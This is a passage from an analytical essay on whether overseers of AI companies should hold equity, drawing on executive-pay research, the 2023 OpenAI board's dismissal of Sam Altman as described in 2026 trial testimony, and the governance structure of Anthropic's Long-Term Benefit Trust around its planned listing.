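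The design also has a weakness, because the executives' holdings resulted from earlier choices even though the danger was unexpected. Gormley and colleagues found that the executives' age, their time in the job and the company's finances didn't explain the results, but they could not completely rule out that naturally bold people had ended up with more options.

### Bank chiefs with fortunes in shares

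Before the 2008 financial crisis, the heads of large American banks held a lot of stock in their own banks. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, examined the holdings of 95 of them at the end of 2006. Their shares and options were worth $87.5 million on average, and the median chief executive's were worth more than eight times her total pay that year. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held over $1 billion and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers over $900 million.

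Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that banks came through the crisis better when their chief executives had more at stake, which counts against the idea that owning shares makes people careful. When a chief executive's delta was one standard deviation higher, or nearly five times as large, the bank's shares returned 9.6 percentage points less between July 2007 and December 2008, and its return on equity was about 10 percentage points lower. Options and cash bonuses had no clear effect once the researchers allowed for other differences between banks.

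The chief executives don't seem to have foreseen the crisis. More than three-quarters reported no share sales during it, and on average they lost about $31 million on their shares, although the median loss was $5 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that those with the largest stakes mistakenly thought the risks they took were good for shareholders and for themselves.

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) set out the opposing view that pay schemes led banks to take excessive risks that benefited executives at the expense of long-term shareholders. Executives lost money in the crash, but they could still have benefited if they had taken out a lot beforehand. Having already taken out so much may also have made them less careful with the rest. Fahlenbrach and Stulz acknowledge that executives received large amounts of cash from bonuses and share sales.

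The bank study can't prove that shares caused the losses. A bank that had taken large risks successfully for years would have a higher share price, so its chief executive's holdings would be worth more by 2006. Fahlenbrach and Stulz controlled for the bank's size and its share performance in 2006, but those controls may not remove all of this effect. When they measured ownership as a percentage of the bank instead of in dollars, they found no reliable link with share returns.

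Even so, the study counts against the claim that an overseer needs shares to investigate danger properly. The people running the banks could lose tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and they could order any analysis they wanted. The carcinogen study found that executives with more share exposure took more precautions after an official list had made the danger public. No such list existed for the banks' risks. An AI overseer judging a new kind of model is in a position more like that of the bankers, because she would have to recognize the danger before anyone had confirmed it.

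### Product recalls

The evidence closest to AI safety comes from companies whose products can injure people. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, argue that stock options make chief executives less cautious, which leads to more product safety problems. According to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, they studied companies with sales and assets of at least $10 million in two industries that the Food and Drug Administration regulates. They compared the proportion of a chief executive's pay that came in options over two years with the company's recalls in the following year.

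Companies that paid more in options were more likely to have a product recall, and had more of them. Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016) quotes a press report that raising options from 25% to 75% of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35%. If that is a proportional increase, a company with a 10% chance of a recall would have a 13.5% chance. The effect is modest for such a large change in pay, but it would matter a great deal if the product could cause a catastrophe.

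The link was also weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives, according to a summary by North Carolina State University. This may be because founders care about the company for reasons besides their pay, or because they already own so many shares that a few more options make little difference.

Like any simple comparison of pay and risk, the study can't rule out that something else about a company explains both. For example, a company with an ambitious range of new products might both pay in options and have more recalls. Measuring pay before the recalls rules out the possibility that the recalls caused the pay, but the company may have been risky all along. Recalls are also an imperfect sign of carelessness, since a company that looks hard for defects will find more of them.

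The study did not examine restricted stock, so it is stronger evidence for banning options for people who make safety decisions than for banning all equity.

### Options and shares for outside directors

Outside directors are more like AI overseers than chief executives are, because they supervise a company without running it. In *A Dual Agency View of Board Compensation*, Deutsch, Keil and Laamanen (2011) studied companies from 1997 to 2006 in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies. They found that companies took more risk when they gave stock options to the chief executive, outside directors or both.

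In an earlier paper, *The Influence of Outside Directors' Stock-Option Compensation on Firms' R&D* (2007), Deutsch found that S&P 1500 companies that included options in their outside directors' pay did more research and development. This suggests that directors' pay can affect what a company does, even though directors don't manage it day to day. But research spending is a poor measure of danger, because at an AI company it could pay for a more powerful model or for the tests that keep that model from being released too early.

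Boumosleh (2012), in *Firm investment decisions, dividend policy*, used companies' dividends to judge their appetite for risk, and concluded that giving options to outside directors increases it. Dividends are a doubtful measure here, because option holders have a reason to dislike them whatever their attitude to risk. Boumosleh also concluded that options bring directors' attitudes to risk into line with managers'. Shareholders who think directors are too timid might welcome that, but it would be a serious defect in a body whose job is to stop managers from putting the public at risk.

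Stock options may affect directors differently from the executives they supervise. *Performance Feedback and Firm Risk Taking* argues that when a company has been doing badly, valuable options make its chief executive more cautious, because her job and pay are already in danger. An outside director usually has another career and depends less on the company, so she has less to lose from another risky decision.

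The most relevant finding on plain stock comes from Yuval Deutsch and Mike Valente of York University in Canada. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The trouble with stock compensation* reports that they linked paying outside directors in stock to worse treatment of people other than shareholders, including on measures of environmental performance and human rights. They concluded that stock gives directors a reason to ignore these groups, and suggested rewarding directors for protecting a broader range of interests.

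This evidence is close to the concern about AI overseers, since it involves outside directors, stock and harm to other people. But it shows only a correlation between pay and conduct. A company run mainly for its shareholders might choose both to pay directors in stock and to neglect everyone else, in which case changing the directors' pay might not change how it treats anyone.

### Applying the findings to AI overseers

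The volatility of a company's shares can be unrelated to the danger it poses to the public. An AI company could double its share volatility by borrowing heavily, without changing its models. It could also release a model that helped criminals to attack hospitals, and its share price might barely move if nobody could trace the attacks or make the company pay. So we can't tell from the finding that options increase volatility how much they would increase the chance of such an accident. The studies of recalls and of directors' treatment of outsiders deal with harm more directly, but their methods are weaker at separating cause from coincidence.

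These studies also mostly compare people who have more equity with people who have less, while the Trust's members have none. Extrapolating to them from bank chiefs with $87 million each would be risky, particularly since a chief executive with no shares would still have a salary and a job to protect. Trustees and outside directors also have different powers from executives. An executive can quietly change a company's borrowing or research budget, while an overseer mostly approves or blocks what others propose.

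Shares probably make executives cautious because much of their own wealth is in one company and they can't afford to lose it. Losing $10 billion on its stake would hurt the Foundation, but its directors would keep their houses and pensions. They may therefore feel less of the fear that made executives reduce borrowing after a carcinogen scare, while still wanting the extra money for their charitable work. The Foundation's shares would then be a weaker safeguard than an equivalent personal stake held by a chief executive, unless its directors dreaded cancelling grants as much as executives dread losing their own wealth.

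In the bank study, banks whose chiefs held more options did no worse in the crisis, but this is weak evidence that the Foundation's warrant is harmless. Fahlenbrach and Stulz point out that options behave much like shares when the share price is already well above the price at which the holder can buy. At the end of 2006, only 12% of the bank chiefs' existing options would have been worthless if used immediately. The Foundation's warrant pays only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold, so it started out much more like a bet on extreme success than most of the bankers' options were.

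## OpenAI's board without equity and the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could share the profits while the nonprofit's board kept control. In November 2023 that board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and five days later it took him back.

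Much of the detail comes from sworn testimony at a trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, had sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, for abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. He also sued Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion. The witnesses described events from two and a half years earlier, and several had reputations or large fortunes to protect.

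### Capped profits and restricted votes

OpenAI (2019) called the new arm a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. All investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to its charter, a statement of its mission, came before their own financial stakes.

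Only a minority of OpenAI's directors could hold financial stakes in its for-profit arm at any one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the mission. OpenAI gave payouts to these groups as an example. This voting rule was much stricter than Delaware's ordinary test, which generally ignores gains that all stockholders share.

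OpenAI's rules on directors' financial stakes did not address whether they worked for the company. Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024), so he apparently counted as a director without a stake even though he ran the company.

The nonprofit also had a financial stake. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, explained the terms that applied from 2023. Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay everyone the maximum they were due. Of this, $92 billion would go to Microsoft and $6.08 billion, or about 2%, to the nonprofit in return for intellectual property valued at $60.8 million. After that, the nonprofit would receive everything left.

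If OpenAI had eventually paid out $500 billion on these terms, the nonprofit would have received about $231 billion. Its claim was therefore a little like the Foundation's present warrant, because most of the money would come only if the company succeeded on an enormous scale. The prospect was also receding. *Non-profit motives* reports a rule change that would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. (OpenAI removed the caps altogether when it restructured in October 2025.)

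So the directors had an institutional reason to want OpenAI to make a lot of money. But investors valued the company at only about $86 billion in late 2023, and the nonprofit's large payout was a distant possibility.

### The board's complaint about Altman

The board had six members in November 2023. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, Brockman (the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These three held no equity in OpenAI, according to the board's announcement of the dismissal (OpenAI, 2023). Sutskever did hold equity, and he told the court that his stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026.

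The three outsiders made up only half of the board, so they presumably needed Sutskever's vote to remove Altman. He voted with them, and the decision was 4–0. According to Reuters (2026), Sutskever had been considering action against Altman for at least a year.

The board said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made its job harder. It gave no examples. At the trial, Toner attributed the dismissal to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to a single cause. She said the process began when Sutskever approached her with his concerns. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board that accused Altman of setting executives against one another and of a "consistent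 pattern of lying". The memo also accused him of creating an environment that was bad for developing AI safely, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026).

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. McCauley said that she had come to doubt what Altman told her, and that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors only if its managers kept the board informed. Toner found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing much.

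Altman rejected this description, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the board's statement hadn't convinced him and that he thought jealousy or miscommunication might have been involved.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of discussion, a nine-member jury found against Musk because he had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. It also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped it to do so, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains.

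If the directors' account is accurate, they dismissed Altman because they didn't trust him to tell them what OpenAI was doing. They had the legal power to stop almost anything the company did, but they relied on him for information about it. They were not voting on whether to release a dangerous model, so the dismissal is only indirect evidence of how a board without equity would treat one.

### Five days in November

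The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November and made Murati interim chief executive. It removed Brockman as chairman but kept him as president, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did, according to GeekWire.

By Saturday, Nadella had asked Microsoft's lawyers to prepare the paperwork for a new company that could hire OpenAI's staff. Reports were already circulating that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted Altman back. On Sunday, Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, replaced Murati as interim chief executive. Late that night, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, where Altman would lead a new AI research group.

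On Monday, most of OpenAI's staff signed an open letter telling the board it wasn't competent to oversee the company. They threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought back Altman and Brockman, and said Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who wanted one. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) gives the number of signatures as nearly 670 out of 700 employees. By Tuesday the count was roughly 745 out of 770, according to Axios' *OpenAI's drama has two likely endings. Microsoft will like either one* (2023). Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, three days after voting to dismiss Altman.

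The remaining directors met with Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. According to Republic World, Sutskever confirmed these talks at the trial and said he had been "not excited" about the idea.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, would chair a new board with Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, although Altman rejoined it later.

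### Why the threat to leave worked

OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares to Thrive Capital, an investment firm, and possibly other buyers, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close at the beginning of December, and the buyers hadn't yet sent the money. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. According to SemiAnalysis, key employees each held units that were going to be worth more than $10 million.

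An employee in that position could lose $10 million because of a decision by outside directors who would lose nothing. Investors also stood to lose a lot. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that some considered writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero. Microsoft had told its own board in January 2023 that it expected to make $92 billion from its $13 billion investment. Nadella testified that he had wanted to protect and fight for that investment.

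None of these people could outvote the directors, but they could take away things OpenAI needed. The staff could leave, and investors could refuse to invest more. Microsoft also supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models.

The employees' threat had a weakness, because leaving would probably also have ended the share sale. One former employee told Business Insider that the threat was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Microsoft's offer made the threat much harder to dismiss, because staff could move together to a rich employer that could make up some of their losses. Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement made the threats considerably more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Nadella said he made the offer because employees were already planning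 to leave, and he didn't want them to start a separate company or go to competitors.

The directors had no shares to lose, but the staff's threat to leave for Microsoft moved them because it endangered the nonprofit's mission, which they cared about. A nonprofit with almost no researchers could do little to make advanced AI safe, and at Microsoft those researchers could carry on building the same models under directors who had no comparable mandate. Toner said that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. An unselfish director could reasonably conclude that she would do less harm by giving way.

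*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calls staff and suppliers with large stakes in a company's future profits "superstakeholders". It argues that AI companies have protected their boards from ordinary shareholders but not from superstakeholders, on whom the companies depend unusually heavily for scarce talent and computing power. OpenAI fits this description closely. It had given employees equity to recruit them, and that equity gave them a strong reason to resist when the board acted against the chief executive.

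### Money, loyalty and a badly handled dismissal

Employees also had other reasons to sign the letter. Some presumably admired Altman, who had led OpenAI through its success with ChatGPT. He and Brockman also seem to have campaigned for support. McCauley testified that the board heard reports that the two men were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

But not everyone signed out of loyalty to Altman. Murati signed despite her complaints about his conduct. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO", but that millions of dollars and equity were at stake. According to a court report republished by SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. The 745 signatures don't show how many people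 signed for each reason.

The board also explained itself badly. It told employees that Altman had not been candid, but not what about. Nadella said he couldn't get a straight answer from the directors, and described their handling of the matter as "amateur city". The Sutskever memo might have persuaded some staff if the board had been willing to publish parts of it. But Murati signed the letter despite already having her own concerns about Altman's honesty, so a fuller explanation might not have been enough.

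The directors also prepared poorly. They had not secured Microsoft's support or given it time to react. Their first interim chief executive joined the revolt within three days. Sutskever testified that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know about Microsoft's plan to hire OpenAI's staff.

The directors might have made these mistakes even if they had all had money at risk. Sutskever did, and he seems to have foreseen the reaction no better than the others. A director also didn't need to own shares to ask how employees would react to losing their share sale.

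### Who chose the new directors

McCauley said that she had understood the nonprofit's structure as a way to resist pressure from investors. After the crisis, Microsoft, an investor, helped to choose the new board. Nadella acknowledged messages in which he objected to some candidates and supported others. GeekWire reports that he opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board.

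Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft had in effect chosen the nonprofit's directors. Nadella replied that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion, and that the board could have ignored it. Taylor pointed out that the outgoing directors formally appointed the new ones. Nadella and Taylor may both be right, but a board that had just given in to a threat of mass resignation could not easily ignore an investor who had offered jobs to its entire staff.

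Nadella said he mostly proposed general business leaders because he thought the company's problem was instability, not safety. Campbell was concerned that the new members lacked the safety experience of the directors they replaced. Fortune (2023) described Taylor and Summers as friendlier to investors. Most of the directors who used their power against the chief executive lost their seats, which gave their successors good reason to be wary of doing the same.

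### Would shares have changed the outcome?

Sutskever, who had a stake in OpenAI, is the closest comparison. He still started the process and voted for the dismissal, then changed his mind because, as he told the court, "the company would be destroyed" otherwise. He may have been worried about his fortune, his life's work or both. Toner and McCauley also gave way, although they had no financial stake in OpenAI.

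Having no equity probably made it easier for the outside directors to act. They removed a successful chief executive about two weeks before a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. If they had planned to sell shares of their own, they would have had an obvious reason to wait, or to decide that his lack of candour was tolerable. Whether or not they were right about Altman, this is evidence for keeping shares away from overseers, because the directors could judge his conduct without considering what it would cost them.

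But having no equity didn't help the directors make Altman's dismissal last. They needed enough of the staff to stay and somebody willing to keep paying for the computers, and the directors' own finances had little to do with either.

The board might have had a better chance of keeping Altman out if it had waited until the share sale closed. Employees would have received their money and had less reason to fear an immediate loss, though they would still have wanted their remaining shares to keep their value. The board could also have prepared an explanation for the staff and agreed on a successor willing to defend the decision. Microsoft could still have offered every employee a job despite these steps.

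## How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is built

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, a few months before OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. Unlike those directors, Anthropic's trustees can't remove the chief executive by their own vote, because they sit outside the board and only choose some of its members.

The arrangement changed in 2026 as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it filed a prospectus to list on the Nasdaq under the ticker ANT. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, the company hoped to sell roughly $100 billion of shares, and people familiar with the matter expected a valuation of between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. At that valuation, even a millionth of the company would be worth at least $1.5 million, so a tiny shareholding could make a trustee rich.

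### A share that pays nothing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which means its trustees must serve a purpose rather than particular people. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people, such as the children of someone who has died. The trust's purpose matches the one in the company's charter, which, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

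The Trust's property is its Class T share, which has votes but no economic rights. The Trust is also banned from selling the share, which matters because a rival or a large investor might pay a great deal to choose directors of a trillion-dollar company.

The Trust used to hold 1,000 of these shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong forum post interpreting the company's charter. Anthropic merged them into one in September 2026.

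The trustees own no equity in the company either, so their stake, s, is zero in the earlier sum of gains and losses. They can be paid a fixed fee for their time without gaining a reason to favour a release, because the fee wouldn't rise with the share price. But a large fee could make a trustee reluctant to risk losing her seat, especially if the company's managers could influence the amount. A trustee who expected to join Anthropic afterwards, with a grant of shares, would also have a reason to please its managers while she was still overseeing them.

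An outsider would therefore want to know how much trustees earn and whether they must wait before buying shares or taking a job at the company. These terms would normally be in the trust agreement, which loops reported was not public in early October 2026. Later that month, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, also described the Trust's rules as undisclosed. An outsider can easily verify the missing share from the charter, but not these other parts of the insulation.

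### Nine trustees in three years

The first five trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action; Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND; Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher; and Zach Robinson, who ran the charity Effective Ventures US. Matheny left in December 2023. Christiano left in April 2024 to work for the American government's AI Safety Institute.

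Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, joined the Trust in 2025. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, had become a trustee. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined later. But Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the Trust after May 2026, found that only Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke remained. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined them in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

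This turnover is high for a body with a long-term mandate. Of the original five trustees, only Shah, the chair, remains. The one-year terms make it easy to drop a trustee who does no work. They could also make it easy to drop one who causes trouble, but the other trustees make that decision, not the company's managers.

Vacancies can also let fewer trustees choose a director. The trustees vote their single share as a unit, so a trustee in the minority can't use part of it to elect a director of her own. If a simple majority decides, three trustees must agree on a director when the Trust has the five members Anthropic designed it for, but only two must agree when it has three. The same two could also choose the next trustees. For part of 2026, two trustees could probably have decided who would oversee Anthropic.

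### The path to a majority of the board

In 2023, Anthropic planned for the Trust to elect more directors as time passed and the company raised more money. It promised the Trust a majority of the board within four years, or by about September 2027.

The Trust was slow to appoint directors. Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the data company Confluent, joined Anthropic's board in 2024. Los Angeles Times' *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025) reported that the board had five members when the Trust added Hastings in May 2025. The other three were the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; and Yasmin Razavi, an investor.

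Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined on 14 April, and Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority.

With seven directors, that required four from the Trust. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan were three of them. Anthropic had not said who appointed Liddell, and observers disagreed about the fourth. Kingston first assumed it was Liddell, then decided Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei.

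The charter suggests that Liddell is the better candidate, although loops identified him by elimination and not from any announcement. loops reads the charter as giving two seats to common shareholders, one to preferred shareholders (investors whose shares carry special rights) and four to the Trust. The Amodeis hold the two common seats and Razavi the preferred one, which leaves the Trust's seats for everyone else. Ordinary stockholders, not the Trust, also elect Daniela Amodei in the structure for the listing, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

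Whether the Trust chose Liddell or Daniela Amodei affects how much its majority mattered. Liddell came from outside the company, while Amodei is a co-founder who helps run it and has a very large stake. A majority that depended on her vote would have done little to separate safety decisions from financial interests. The table assumes the Trust chose Liddell.

| Date | Directors chosen by the Trust | Other directors |
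|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 2: Kreps, Hastings | 3: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Razavi |
| February 2026 | 3: Kreps, Hastings, Liddell | 3: the same |
| April 2026 | 4: Kreps, Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan | 3: the same |
| After 22 May 2026 | 3: Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan | 3: the same |

Kreps resigned on 22 May, so the Trust's majority among sitting directors lasted less than six weeks. The Trust still had the right to fill his seat, but the seat was empty when loops described the board on 7 October. In the meantime, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. If the Trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had wanted to release it, he would have decided.

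This majority took years to build, and the trustees left it incomplete for more than four months. That fits the worry that overseers without shares may not try hard enough. But the trustees may have struggled to find a suitable director, or decided to wait until Anthropic had settled its structure for the listing. An unpublished voting agreement, to which the Trust seems to be a party, might also have limited whom they could choose.

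### Five classes of shares and the founders' vote

Anthropic divides its shares into five classes for the listing, so that someone can have a large claim on its profits without much control, or a lot of control without such a claim.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share; 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, with one share | 50.1% on general matters | No |
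| T | The Trust, with one share | Elects and removes the Trust's directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, with some legal exceptions | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class N shares normally turn into Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. (He also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.)

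The members of Founder LLC are Anthropic's seven co-founders. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of them can direct 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Selling more Class A shares to the public doesn't reduce this percentage.

This power covers the election of directors outside the Trust's group and most other shareholder votes. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the company told investors that the arrangement could also obstruct an unwanted merger or takeover. The founders can't use the Class F share to elect the Trust's directors. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the founders' 50.1% and the Trust's majority of seats shouldn't be added together as if they were parts of one vote.

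The founders lose some of this power when a majority of them can't agree, because the Class F share then generally follows the votes of the Class A shareholders. With seven founders voting, one side will always have at least four. But if one left and the remaining six split evenly, the other shareholders could in effect decide the vote.

A founder can lose her place in Founder LLC if she quits Anthropic, dies or sells too many shares, or if the others remove her "for cause", meaning serious misconduct or a similar reason. The special vote begins to expire when no more than two founders or their successors remain. The founders must therefore keep a good deal of stock to keep control, whereas trustees can have power only if they own none.

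The founders have also pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity. If they keep that promise, they would personally lose less from a delay, but their charities would receive less money, so the founders would still have a financial reason to avoid one.

When Anthropic created the Trust in 2023, it said it was concerned that shareholders elect directors and push them towards profit. After the listing, outside shareholders cannot elect any director against the founders' wishes. The Trust now most needs to restrain the founders, who manage the company and own a great deal of it. Anthropic answers that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If that is true, they should rarely disagree with the Trust, but a check is most useful when it is false.

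### The seventh director

Reports of the new structure appear to conflict over how many directors the Trust chooses. The Straits Times and Bilanz both report that it chooses four of the seven. According to an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, the Trust elects three directors by itself, and the founders' majority lets them decide who fills another three seats. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, must consent to that person's appointment or removal.

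These accounts are compatible if the first two count the seventh seat as the Trust's. But to predict a disputed vote, it is more accurate to say the Trust has three seats and shares a fourth with the founders.

Neither side can fill the shared seat alone, so the seventh director will probably be someone both accept. The Trust can't remove her for ignoring its advice unless the committee agrees, and the committee apparently can't replace her with someone the Trust hasn't nominated. She could be the most independent person on the board, or the one who tries hardest not to offend anyone.

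The two sides might also fail to agree, which would leave the seat empty and six directors who could split three to three. Before the listing, the chief executive could break such a tie. If Anthropic keeps that rule, an empty seat would favor the founders, and a committee they controlled would have little reason to approve a nominee who might vote against them.

The new structure seems to weaken the Trust. Under the earlier charter, as loops describes it, the Trust elected four directors without needing anyone's consent, unless the unpublished voting agreement required it. Common shareholders elected two, and preferred investors elected one. The founders now control the election of three directors and have a say over a fourth. Investors no longer have their own seat, and the Trust can no longer replace a majority of the board by itself.

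The balance may shift again once the founders are gone. The Class A shareholders would then elect the three directors whom the founders now choose, and thezvi expects the Trust to run the company in practice. The Standard reports that the board will then split into three groups with three-year terms, so only about a third of directors will come up for election each year. This would slow down an outside investor trying to take over the board, but it need not slow down the Trust as long as the trustees keep their right to remove directors between elections.

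### What the Trust could do about a dangerous release

If the trustees believed a new model was too dangerous to release and Dario Amodei disagreed, they couldn't order him to wait. Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, though in its announcement of Bernanke's appointment it describes the Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI".

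The trustees would first have to know about the danger. The Trust's right to notice of major actions covers, for example, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares, according to loops. Selling access to a model while keeping it on Anthropic's own computers may not count as a transfer. If it doesn't, the trustees would depend on the company's managers or directors to tell them what the safety tests had found.

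The trustees could then advise the managers to delay the release, since the Trust's role includes advising them on major decisions about AI risks. If that failed, the trustees could ask the directors to intervene, and a majority of the board could insist on a delay.

The three directors whom only the Trust elects might refuse to help. They have the same legal duties as the rest of the board and don't have to follow the trustees' instructions. The Trust could replace all three, perhaps quickly, because there are no other Class T shareholders to persuade. But the replacements would need time to understand the model and its test results, and managers might release the model in the meantime.

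Even three directors loyal to the Trust would be one vote short of a majority on a full board of seven. They would need the vote of the seventh director or one of the founders' choices. A director chosen by the founders might join them if the evidence were alarming enough, but the Trust would then be relying on persuasion rather than a power of its own.

A veto would be much simpler, because the trustees could stop the release by voting against it. Bilanz states that the Trust can block important company decisions. That could refer to unpublished rights to refuse consent to particular transactions, such as a merger, or to the Trust's influence through its directors. Neither would be a general right to stop a model. A veto over ordinary product releases is unlikely, because the prospectus denies that the Trust has any authority over management.

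The trustees' lack of a financial stake also offers less protection because they choose some of the directors but don't make the decisions themselves. The directors who would vote on the delay can hold equity. Hastings and the Amodeis do, and Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, largely in stock and options.

This could still improve decisions if the trustees choose well. Because they gain nothing from the share price, they have no financial reason to prefer directors who will push for faster growth. They can look for people who will read safety reports closely and tell the chief executive when they disagree. The Trust appears to have chosen both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, so its selections may affect what the board learns long before any dispute.

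Leaving the decision itself to directors also has advantages. They see more of the company's information than trustees do, and have to consider the downsides of a delay as well as what it would prevent. A part-time trustee with a veto might block a useful model because she had misunderstood a test. The power to remove directors can influence them even if no one uses it, since a director who wants to keep her seat has reason to take the trustees' concerns seriously.

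Anthropic has also made it easier to defend a delay to investors. According to NDTV Profit, it warns them that pursuing its public purpose could mean postponing or abandoning profitable opportunities, and that the interests of the Trust and the founders may differ from theirs. Anyone who buys shares after reading this can hardly claim surprise if the board holds back a model. But directors are only allowed to be cautious, not required to be, so the trustees still have to appoint people who will use that freedom.

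## Who can overrule or remove a disinterested overseer

Suppose Anthropic's trustees want to hold back a model for a year, and nearly all the shareholders think this is foolish. If nobody can remove the trustees, the decision will stand even if it is foolish, and the trustees will lose no money because they own no shares. But if the shareholders can remove them, the trustees may avoid even correct decisions that would anger shareholders.

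A large majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change or end the Trust. OpenAI's investors have no such power over the Foundation, which answers to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

### Anthropic's investor override

In 2023, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow as the Trust gained more power over the board. The Trust's legal advisers, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that the override protects stockholders from the trustees. They said it should become harder to use because more powerful technology would call for a firmer commitment. They also wrote that Anthropic saw the Trust as "a kind of modest experiment", which is a good reason to keep a way of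 ending it.

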